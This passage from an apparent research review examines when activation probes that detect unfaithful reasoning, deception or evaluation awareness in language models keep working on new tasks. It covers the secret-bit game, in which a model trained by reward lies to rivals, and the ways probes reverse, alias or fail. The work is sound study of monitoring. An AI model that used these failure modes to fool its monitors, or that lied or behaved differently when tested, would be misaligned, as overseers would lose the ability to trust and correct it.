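Practical IRM relied on the unstable feature even more than ordinary training did. Its condition applies to an average over all the scores, so overconfidence at one score can cancel underconfidence at another. Adding any number of training families in which the second feature agrees more than 72% of the time would produce the same predictor.

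IRM in its original form, with an unrestricted classifier, would find the stable feature here. But exact conditions are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. In another example, Kamath and colleagues moved the probabilities in three families by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. Enforcing the practical condition exactly then left only a predictor that ignores its input. A developer who refits a probe therefore has to allow some disagreement, and there is no principled rule for how much.

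### What two, three and ten families reveal

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many families IRM needs. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every family, while others, which have *d* dimensions, relate to it differently in each. All the features are normally distributed within each class. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than *d* families, even with unlimited data from each.

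An invented example with two cues shows why. In algebra, length averages +2 in unfaithful traces and −2 in faithful ones, while hesitation averages +1 and −1. On science questions, length averages ±1 and hesitation ±2. Both cues have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and unfaithful traces are equally common in both families. Neither cue alone has the same averages in both families, but their sum averages ±3 in both, so it passes the test perfectly. In a third family where both cues average ±1, the sum would average only ±2 and fail the test. Without that third family, the developer might use the sum on a target where both cues are reversed, and the probe would rank traces backwards.

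The table applies the theorem to ten family-specific dimensions. Its last column is based on a separate, made-up assumption that some mechanism takes an unusual form in one family out of five and that the developer draws the source families at random.

| Source families | Pairs to compare | Family-specific dimensions that an apparently invariant predictor can still use | Chance that no source shows the unusual form |
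|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 51% |
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 11% |

An eleventh family would remove the last dimension, but only in this linear model. Nobody knows how many of a probe's 4,096 activations vary in family-specific ways. If the probe uses only 14 directions, about as many as Yoo and Skapars selected for sandbagging, 15 families would be enough under the model's assumptions.

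The number of families is also misleading if they are all alike. Mirtaheri and Belkin's four question sets and three forms of hint make twelve combinations, which a developer could treat as twelve families. All twelve use multiple-choice questions with an explicit hint, so comparing them can't show what changes when the answer is free text. Under the stability assumption, a developer would assume that whatever mechanisms the twelve share carry over to free text.

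Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many source families may not be enough if other families can vary in a way that never appears among the sources. They also prove that almost any two can be enough if a few parameters describe all the families and the probabilities are analytic functions of these parameters. An analytic function's behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim consider this assumption too strong, and it does seem hard to defend for transfer from algebra to commonsense tasks.

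### Replies to the criticisms

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's condition. It uses only stable features on nearly all the training data but switches to unstable ones on inputs far from that data. In a sufficiently distant family where the unstable features reverse, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. They also show that several proposed alternatives to IRM have the same problem.

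One reply is that IRM failed because its requirement was too weak. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim note that if the loss counts errors, IRM requires only that the families agree on which scores mean a greater than 50% chance of unfaithful reasoning. A score that means 55% in one family and 95% in another would meet this requirement. Their fix, α-IRM, varies the relative weight of false alarms and misses, and requires one classifier to be optimal in every family at every weighting. This is equivalent to requiring equal curves, so Theorem 2 applies. They leave open whether α-IRM works on finite samples.

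This doesn't fully answer Rosenfeld and colleagues. The sum of length and hesitation has exactly equal curves in the two families, yet it doesn't transfer. This case would contradict Theorem 2 if the faithfulness assumption didn't exclude it. That assumption is plausible for a probe the developer fixed before looking at the families, since two differences would have to cancel by chance. It is much less plausible after a search through thousands of directions for one on which the families agree, because the search will find such cancellations if they exist. A refitted probe should therefore be tested on at least one labelled family that wasn't used to refit it.

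Another reply is to improve the training method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM and compares the two on handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue. On one version of this task, the loss in the test environment was 0.73 for ordinary training, 0.47 for practical IRM and 0.29 for the new method, close to the 0.24 of an ideal predictor. On another version, the loss was 0.64 for the new method and 0.69 for practical IRM, the same as always answering 50%. These results are encouraging, but the problems were small and the researchers knew which cue was unstable.

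### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, aim for protection against shifts of limited size. They predict a numerical outcome by squared error and call the variable that marks the differences, here the task family, the anchor. Each trace has a residual, the label minus the score. Anchor regression splits it into the family's average residual and the trace's deviation from that average, and minimises

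mean of (deviation)² + γ × mean of (family average)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises more heavily scores that are systematically too high in one family and too low in another. To compute the fit, the developer centres all the data, multiplies each family's mean activations and mean label by √γ, leaves the deviations from those means unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. This method would suit probes like Mirtaheri and Belkin's, which already use squared error.

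For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the result has the smallest worst-case error over a range of shifts in the directions in which the sources differ. The range grows with γ. A predictor built only on the label's causes protects against arbitrarily large shifts in the inputs but may predict worse under ordinary conditions, and they argue that real shifts are seldom that large.

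Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state that as γ grows without limit, the resulting score satisfies their invariance condition. This seems too strong, because the penalty acts only on each family's average residual. For example, half the traces in each of two families might score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The true chances of unfaithfulness at those scores could be 20% and 80% in one family but 40% and 60% in the other. The average residual would be zero in both families, even though the chance of unfaithfulness at each score differs between them. A developer who uses anchor regression should still plot that chance against the score for each family.

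### Do the causes of a behaviour transfer best?

Many researchers expect a probe to transfer best if it reads the features that cause the behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested a version of this idea by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. Their five tasks were:

- PriceTag, judging whether a price lies between two bounds;
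- IOI, working out which of two named people a sentence refers to;
- RAVEL, recalling facts;
- MMLU, the general-knowledge questions;
- UnlearnHP, following an instruction.

To find causal features, they started from a simple causal model of each task, such as one that compares the price with each bound. They then looked for a part of the activations that plays the role of a variable in that model. A part counted only if copying it from one prompt into another changed the answer as the causal model predicted.

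They trained linear probes on these causal features, on the last token of the prompt, and on "background" activations outside the causal features. They then changed each task in two ways and measured the probes' AUROC.

| Task and change | Background | Last token | Causal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| PriceTag, typos | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
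| IOI, new language | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| IOI, rephrased | 0.749 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| RAVEL, new language | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| RAVEL, new worked examples | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| MMLU, new option symbols | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| UnlearnHP, longer | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.650 |

The averages are 0.68 for background, 0.71 for the last token and 0.78 for causal features. On the unchanged tasks they were 0.73, 0.88 and 0.90, so causal features lost 0.12, a large drop but smaller than the last token's 0.17. Their advantage over the last token came entirely from the first three tasks, as the two probes scored almost the same on MMLU and UnlearnHP. On rephrased IOI prompts, the background probe scored highest of the three.

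Huang and colleagues got better results from counterfactual simulation, which isn't an ordinary probe. It copies the causal feature from a new prompt into several prompts that the model had answered correctly, and measures how reliably the answers change as the causal model predicts. It was the best method on eight of the ten changed tasks, with an AUROC of 0.997 on IOI in a new language, and improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods. It depends on a causal model of the task, and no such model seems to exist yet for reliance on a hint.

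Huang and colleagues' result is compatible with Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's simulation, although adding non-causal features to a causal one improved accuracy there, because the shifts were different. Huang and colleagues chose to change only what was irrelevant to solving the task. In a selection diagram of that shift, S would point at the background and not at the task's own mechanism, which favours features that belong to that mechanism. In the simulation, some mechanisms behind the non-causal features also matched the target in one source or the other, and the diagram showed which source to use for each.

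A developer without a diagram can't combine sources in this way. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim note that the representation in their simulation is no longer transportable under the stability assumption alone. But the developer doesn't have to restrict the probe to causes of the label. In the earlier simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the classifier that used one effect of the label did better in the target than the one that used the label's direct causes. Comparing the sources would have given no reason to reject the better classifier.

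A feature can also help cause the behaviour without being a reliable way to detect it. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it ends up right. The same could happen with hints, because the activations that record which option the hint names may help cause a motivated answer but are also present in aligned traces.

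## Checking whether the training data can tell two labels apart

Comparing source families can't reveal a fault that all of them share. Suppose the developer took the faithful traces in every family from questions that Llama solved without a hint, and the unfaithful ones from questions it failed. A probe that detects only whether Llama failed the question would then look perfect in every family, and its curves would agree. More traces of the same kind wouldn't help, because the labels "unfaithful" and "failed" would agree on those too.

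When the intended label equals another label on every training example, the fit can't determine which of the two the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing*.

This is also a failure of overlap, but in the labels. The competing label *c* is +1 for a failed question and −1 for a solved one. The source contains only traces with y = c, while the target may also contain unfaithful traces on questions the model solved and faithful traces on questions it failed. Even if each combination of labels has the same distribution of activations in both families, so that P\*(x | y, c) = P(x | y, c), the source has no traces from which to estimate that distribution for the missing combinations.

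### A secret told to allies and denied to rivals

Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where a system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the value each letter stands for changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a letter.

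| Trial | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes | Letter, if L means 0 and K means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 | L |
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 | K |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 | L |

The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. A developer who has never caught the model lying would have only the ally trials.

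In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the prompt. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

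The second score shows that the model still represented the truth. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model no longer did, or that it had learned to hide the truth. Other researchers have also found probes that score below chance. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.374 for prompted deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains that result, only that a score below 0.5 is not by itself evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

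The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can fit both cases, so the mixed probe must be using something else in the activations.

Aliasing doesn't always reverse the probe. On four other reward-trained models that almost always lied to rivals, the ally-trained probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056. But it scored 0.815 and 0.969 on a Llama and a Mistral model that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The labels on ally trials were the same in all these cases, so the developer couldn't have used them to predict the outcome.

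### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Suppose the developer fits one probe to the secret bit and another to the prescribed answer, both on ally trials. The two labels are identical on every one of these trials, so both fits minimise the same quantity and produce probes with the same weights and scores.

Now take a random rival trial whose bit is 1, with score s₁, and one whose bit is 0, with score s₀. The prescribed answer is 0 on the first trial and 1 on the second. Counting ties as half,

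AUROC for the secret bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

One of the two scores is higher or they are tied, so the probabilities add up to one. The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed that the probabilities add up to one in 751 combinations of setup and layer, but since this follows from the labels alone, the result only checks the code.

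The identity also doesn't show that the probe tracks the prescribed answer. A model that never makes a mistake always gives that answer, so the probe might instead be tracking what the model is about to say.

Negation can reverse a probe in the same way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on statements like those in their training data, but their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. A statement like "Paris is in France" is true when the city and country match. Negating it makes a matching pair false, so a probe that had learned to detect matching pairs would rank the negated statements backwards. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

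### Refitted and frozen probes

Comparing probes across prompts creates a second hazard. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of a system prompt on how Llama-3.1-8B should treat rivals, most with instructions to lie. The model's weights were the same throughout. Researchers can compare the prompts by refitting a probe on the ally trials for each, or by fitting a probe on one reference prompt, freezing it, and applying it to the other 14.

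On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With the most forceful version of the prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so validation on ally trials couldn't have told them apart. A researcher who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that forceful wording makes the model hide the truth.

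Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu also tried a task where the model had to work out the bit from a comparison. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the bit stated in the prompt, scored as low as 0.282 on this task when frozen, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores. For the algebra probe, the frozen score on commonsense questions is relevant to the ranking claim, and the score of a probe refitted with commonsense labels is relevant to the refit claim.

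*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how strongly a probe depends on the prompts used to build it. The probes are meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Each is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. When Noël kept the wording and changed the tasks, the directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 between different wordings.

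The wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's performance was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Noël estimated the reliability of comparisons between these models at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A developer who always introduces hints with the same sentence should probably vary that sentence before adding more questions.

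### How far the secret-bit result reaches

The mixed probe was trained on roughly 700 examples and the ally-trained probe on roughly 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them using equal numbers of examples. Some of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 could therefore come from the extra data, though this doesn't affect the argument about identical labels. Training the mixed probe also requires labelled rival trials, which a developer may not have before catching the model in a lie.

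Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may just be detecting a copy of the prompt. The comparison task partly addresses this concern. In that task, a mixed probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was detectable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. But no model in these tests lied reliably about a bit it had to infer, so the main result remains untested for inferred bits.

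The answers were also single tokens, whereas a chain of thought runs to hundreds of tokens and has no part that corresponds neatly to a prescribed answer. It is also unclear whether the reward-trained Gemma used the information. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### From "quirky" models to conflicting labels

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already described the ambiguity. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In one addition task, the error was adding one to the sum's first digit. They trained probes on Alice's easy problems and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who can check answers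 only on easy problems, where the model is truthful, but needs a probe for hard problems, where it may not be. They noted that training on Alice's examples leaves open whether the probe detects the correct answer or what the model will output.

Probes in middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while those in later layers often followed the output. In the first version of the study, which used only addition, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81 on Bob's hard problems. An expanded version with 12 datasets used a probe trained on Bob's errors as the floor (0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts as the ceiling (0.87). The best method recovered 75% of the gap between them.

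Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well as at its best layer, measured on the kind of data it was trained on. This would probably have helped with the reward-trained Gemma, where the ally-trained probe worked in earlier layers and reversed in later ones. But with the negated statements, it would have selected an early layer, where the probe is reversed. A developer can't tell from the source data which case applies.

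Later experiments use less artificial models. Jayabahu studies models that learned to lie because lying earned a reward, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies censored Chinese models.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied two labels that often agree: whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Four models answered maths and film questions, then said whether they believed their own answers. Lu trained probes for correctness on one subject and tested them on the other, using only cases where the labels conflicted. In all eight transfers, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed order.

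Lu then used all four combinations of the labels to compute a separate direction for each label, averaging over the values of the other. The direction for self-judgement carried over in all eight transfers, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The direction for correctness had AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, which is below chance. So separating the labels in the source data lets the fit distinguish them, but the direction for the intended label may still fail to carry over.

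Many deception probes have a similar ambiguity between lying and being told to lie. Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the same factual statement as its response under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, then fitted a probe to predict which prompt had come first. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with actual lying when the model writes its own answers. With both instructions equally common, on trials where the dishonest one calls for a lie,

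agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

where each *d* is the share of lies under that instruction. A model that always obeys gives an agreement of 1, which is perfect aliasing. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials.

The difference may matter a good deal in practice. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for lies a model was instructed to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. A detector that had mostly learned to recognise the instruction would produce this gap, though other differences between the two kinds of lies could also contribute to it.

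### Labels that coincide with unfaithfulness

In hint data, a probe could learn at least four other labels instead of unfaithfulness. The table uses the intervention label from the running example and counts a question as too hard if the model gets it wrong without a hint.

| Competing label | How it can coincide with "unfaithful" | Faithful traces that separate them | Unfaithful traces that separate them |
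|---|---|---|---|
| A hint is present | Faithful traces come from prompts without hints | A hint names the answer the model would give anyway | None, since the label requires a hint to remove |
| The question is too hard | Every hint names the correct answer | A hint names the model's own wrong answer | A hint changes a right answer to a wrong one |
| The answer is wrong | All questions are ones the model can solve | A hint names the model's own wrong answer | A hint changes a wrong answer to the right one |
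| The format is unusual | Only the unfaithful traces come from prompts with a metadata tag | A tag names the answer the model would give anyway | An expert's remark in plain text changes the answer |

Traces from either of the last two columns are enough to make the labels differ, but the developer needs traces from both to cover every combination that might occur in the target.

Angdembay and colleagues removed two of the four competing labels from their hint data by leaving the hint out of the text they gave the probe and using only traces with correct answers. But every hint named the correct answer, so difficulty still coincided with the label. A control classifier given only the question reached AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.664 on the two models.

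Mirtaheri and Belkin pointed hints at every option in turn. This keeps the unfaithfulness label from coinciding perfectly with difficulty or with wrong answers, but a strong association can remain. Suppose a model solves 750 of 1,000 five-option questions unaided, and a hint towards any option other than its unaided answer changes its answer 40% of the time. The table counts the traces that end on the hinted option, before the developer removes any that mention the hint.

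| Without the hint | Hinted option | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | right | 750 | 0 |
| Solved | wrong | 0 | 1,200 |
| Failed | right | 0 | 100 |
| Failed | wrong | 250 | 300 |

About 94% of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 25% of the faithful ones. A detector of wrong answers with no information about hints would therefore separate the two with an AUROC of 0.84. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and leave the question to future work.

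The last row is the most useful for checking the probe. In all 550 of its traces, the model failed the question unaided and ended on a wrong answer, so neither difficulty nor a wrong answer can separate the classes. If the probe still ranks these traces well, it must be using something else. But the labels may be noisier here, because a model's answers are probably less stable on questions it can't solve.

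Removing hard questions can eliminate one competing label but make another match faithfulness perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept only questions that the model could answer, so that their probe for dishonesty wouldn't detect ignorance instead. In the running example, this filter would leave only the first two rows, where every faithful trace has a right answer and every unfaithful trace has a wrong one.

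The developer can find such problems before training by counting the traces in each combination of labels and looking for empty or nearly empty cells. Jayabahu suggests a rough minimum of 25 examples on which two labels disagree. If the labels agree on 95% of traces, reaching that minimum takes about 500 traces, and at 99% it takes about 2,500. If they always agree, more traces of the same kind won't help, and the developer has to collect a different kind. The count covers only recorded labels, so it leaves out, for example, whether the model saw a question during its own training.

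## Testing a probe on task families it has not seen

Even if the algebra data contain every combination of labels, the probe may still rely on something that commonsense traces lack. The developer can check this directly by running the probe on labelled traces from task families not used to train it. A few hundred labelled commonsense traces would be best. Without them, the developer can use other held-out families, but then has to assume that they differ from algebra in the same ways that commonsense does.

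### A test procedure

1. Choose the layer, the token, the penalty and the threshold on source families alone, and freeze them along with the weights.
2. Hold out whole families, with their formats and forms of hint, instead of random traces.
3. Train a probe on each family, test it on every other, and report the full table of sources and targets.
4. Train control classifiers on the same labels, giving one only the question and another only the written text, and test them on the same held-out families.
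5. Correct the significance test if the reported layer is the best of several.
6. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions and, where there are enough of them, whole families.

The threshold belongs in the first step because it can fail on a new task even when the probe still ranks traces well. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge each moral dilemma 50 times with a stated opinion from the user and 50 times without. They labelled traces sycophantic if they agreed with an opinion that often changed the answer to that dilemma, and tuned each probe's threshold on a validation set of dilemmas. They scored the probes by multiplying recall by the share of negative traces left unflagged, so guessing scores at most 0.25. A linear probe scored 0.809 on new dilemmas, roughly what 90% recall and a 10% false-positive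 rate would give. On a sarcasm task with the same design, the probes fell to chance. Their AUROCs fell less, so Ivanova and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the threshold. Retuning the threshold on the sarcasm data would have hidden this problem.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same failure for probes that detect harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, these probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

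Testing a probe on a new subject in the same format doesn't show whether it will work on other formats. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies about the other two with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers. The paper cautions that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the examples, and leaves a test across formats to future work. If the developer wants to use the algebra probe on other formats, the held-out family should therefore differ from the training tasks in format as well as in its questions.

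*Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a stricter test, with 29 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Each probe was retrained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one. The best type of probe averaged 0.918, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data. But 22 of the datasets contained only one class, and AUROC can't be computed from a single class. On a task family with only one class, a developer can measure only recall or only the false-positive rate, so it helps to check that a family has both classes before collecting many traces.

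The full table matters because an average can hide differences between transfers. With five families there are 20 transfers. Suppose half score 0.8, which means the probe works, and half score 0.2, which means it ranks traces backwards. The average is 0.5, the same as if the probes were useless on every transfer.

### Controls, layers and resampling

A control classifier shows how much of a probe's success is possible without the activations of interest. The question-only control tests whether difficulty and subject matter could explain that success, and the text-only control does the same for wording and length. Which other controls are needed depends on the label. In the sarcasm task, a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer during the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.83, about as good as the best methods, so a probe that seems to detect sycophancy there may only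 be detecting uncertainty.

The developer can also vary a suspected cue independently of the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to distinguish tests of a model from ordinary use. When ordinary-use prompts had a benchmark format, standard probes classified more than 94% of them as tests.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. Suppose a useless probe's AUROC varies by chance around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.06 at each of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, the best one would average about 0.62. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation is smaller, but a permutation test can measure it. Angdembay and colleagues shuffled the labels, repeated the analysis at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and recorded the best AUROC. After *B* shuffles,

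p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best AUROC is at least the observed best) / (B + 1)

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the resemblance between layers. Averaging over all layers is simpler because no layer has to be chosen, but it weakens any signal that only a few layers carry.

Traces from the same question aren't independent either. Ivanova and colleagues also tested probes on 1,196 traces from 20 questions about everyday physical tasks. Under their labelling rule, each question can supply only one class of trace, so the test has closer to 20 independent examples than 1,196. Resampling whole questions gives a confidence interval that accounts for this, though the interval may change little when each question has only a few traces. Angdembay and colleagues had about 3.8 traces per question, and resampling by question barely changed their interval for a language model that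 judged traces.

Resampling families had a larger effect in their data. A wrong answer alone predicted the human label of unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.696. The 95% interval was 0.662 to 0.734 when they resampled traces, and 0.616 to 0.753 when they resampled the eight combinations of model and subject. With only three or four families, resampling them is unreliable, so the developer should report each family's result separately.

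### Unfaithfulness on right and wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* applies most of this procedure to unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues took 1,303 human-annotated traces from the public release of *FaithCoT-Bench* and split them by whether the answer was right, so that a detector can't score better within either group by recognising wrong answers.

Methods that read only the text did better on traces with right answers than on traces with wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge each trace, had an AUROC of 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Simpler measures, such as how much the answer depends on individual steps, reached 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers. On wrong answers, none of these simpler measures did detectably better than chance.

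Angdembay and colleagues could probe only the two open models in the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They read the activations at the end of each trace, reduced them to 50 directions and fitted a logistic regression. They also trained probes on traces they had constructed, using hints or instructions to justify a given answer, and tested these probes against the human labels. The first two rows of the table give the AUROC at the best layer, and the other rows give the average over all layers.

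| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated, wrong answers | Same kind, cross-validated | 0.709 (p = 0.01 to 0.03) | 0.616 (p = 0.32) |
| Annotated, right answers | Same kind, cross-validated | 0.759 (p = 0.19) | 0.701 (p = 0.014) |
| Annotated, wrong answers | Annotated, right answers | 0.522 (p = 0.46) | 0.574 (p = 0.15) |
| Annotated, right answers | Annotated, wrong answers | 0.529 (p = 0.56) | 0.546 (p = 0.19) |
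| Maths with hints | Annotated, wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.74) |
| Maths with hints | Annotated, right answers | 0.555 (p = 0.11) | 0.425 (p = 0.93) |
| Instructed justifications | Annotated, wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | not given |
| Instructed justifications | Annotated, right answers | 0.557 (p = 0.12) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |

One result not in the table is the closest to the running example. On Llama's wrong answers, probes tested on a benchmark subject left out of their training scored between 0.60 and 0.71. The subjects are as different as algebra and biology, so this is some evidence that an unfaithfulness probe can carry over between task families. But it comes from 144 traces, one model and labels that depend on annotators' judgement.

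Probes trained on one half of the annotated traces didn't transfer detectably to the other half, with average AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Angdembay and colleagues think that unfaithful errors and justifications of right answers may be different phenomena with different directions in activation space, but they caution that the samples are too small to establish this. Llama had 163 traces with right answers, 26 of them unfaithful. With that sample, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06 for a single frozen probe, so the true AUROC would have to be about 0.65 for an 80% chance of detecting transfer. Qwen had 126 traces with wrong answers and 200 with right answers, 48 of them unfaithful. Modest transfer could easily have gone undetected in either model.

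### What transferred to the human labels

The failure of the probes trained on instructed justifications is more surprising. They could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but they never did significantly better than chance on the human labels. A developer who evaluated a probe only on instructed traces could badly overestimate how well it works.

Training the probe on traces with hints worked better, but only in Llama. Llama's training set had 185 traces in which a hint had changed a wrong answer to the right one, and 428 genuine solutions. The resulting probe averaged an AUROC of 0.616 on annotated wrong answers, which is still weak. Angdembay and colleagues had chosen this test and its Qwen counterpart in advance as their main tests, and the Llama result remained significant after correction for running two tests (p = 0.034).

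The controls make this result more convincing. The question-only classifier, which had done better than chance on the hint data, averaged 0.413 on the annotated wrong answers, and a text-based classifier scored 0.476. Neither difficulty nor the measured features of the text easily explains why the activation probe transferred. Noise in the hint labels doesn't seem to explain it either. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 hint traces whose problems Llama had failed repeatedly, the probe averaged 0.596, though with so few traces the result was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

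It is less clear what the probe detected. Every hint trace ended on the right answer, yet the probe transferred to annotated traces with wrong answers, with no detectable transfer to those with right ones. Angdembay and colleagues offer a possible interpretation, which is that the written reasoning may not have produced the answer in either the hint traces or the unfaithful errors. They also found that the main direction separating faithful from unfaithful traces was similar in the hint and instructed data, with a cosine similarity of 0.63. This shared direction pointed slightly away from the one for annotated errors, so the hint probe must have used something less prominent.

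Which source task was useful for training also depended on the model. When the probes were trained on hints in logic questions instead of maths, Llama's no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached an average of 0.553 (p = 0.046). This result was exploratory and uncorrected for the number of targets tested. Qwen had only 70 hint traces for maths, compared with 129 for logic, so sample size may be part of the reason. The developer of the algebra probe therefore can't assume that a source that works for one model will work for another.

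Ivanova and colleagues also tested probes using intervention labels. They told Qwen3-32B that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, trained probes mainly on moral dilemmas, and tested them on the 20 questions about physical tasks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored 0.60 on new dilemmas and 0.67 on the physical tasks, with its threshold unchanged. A classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.65 to 0.40, and GPT-5.2, which read the traces without being given examples, fell from 0.77 to 0.46. The result is encouraging for probes, but it rests on only 20 questions, and probes from the same project failed when the task changed from dilemmas to sarcasm.

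### Deception is a different label

Researchers have tested deception probes on many more datasets, but a deception label usually concerns whether a response misleads someone, while an unfaithfulness label concerns whether the reasoning shows what produced the answer. A model may plan a lie openly in its chain of thought, which makes the response deceptive but the reasoning faithful. In the hinted algebra problem, the model answered correctly and hid nothing about the solution, but its reasoning didn't reveal the hint's influence.

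Deception datasets also differ in what makes an answer deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, distinguish deception defined by context from deception defined by content. In one of their test sets, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, and only the background information in the prompt determines which is deceptive. In another, the scenario and question are the same but the answers differ. A probe that detects false statements could work on the second set but would have nothing to detect in the first.

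Results on deception therefore can't establish that an unfaithfulness probe will carry over to new tasks, but they do show how much a probe's performance can vary when researchers keep a label's name and change the task.

### Good and bad transfer of deception probes

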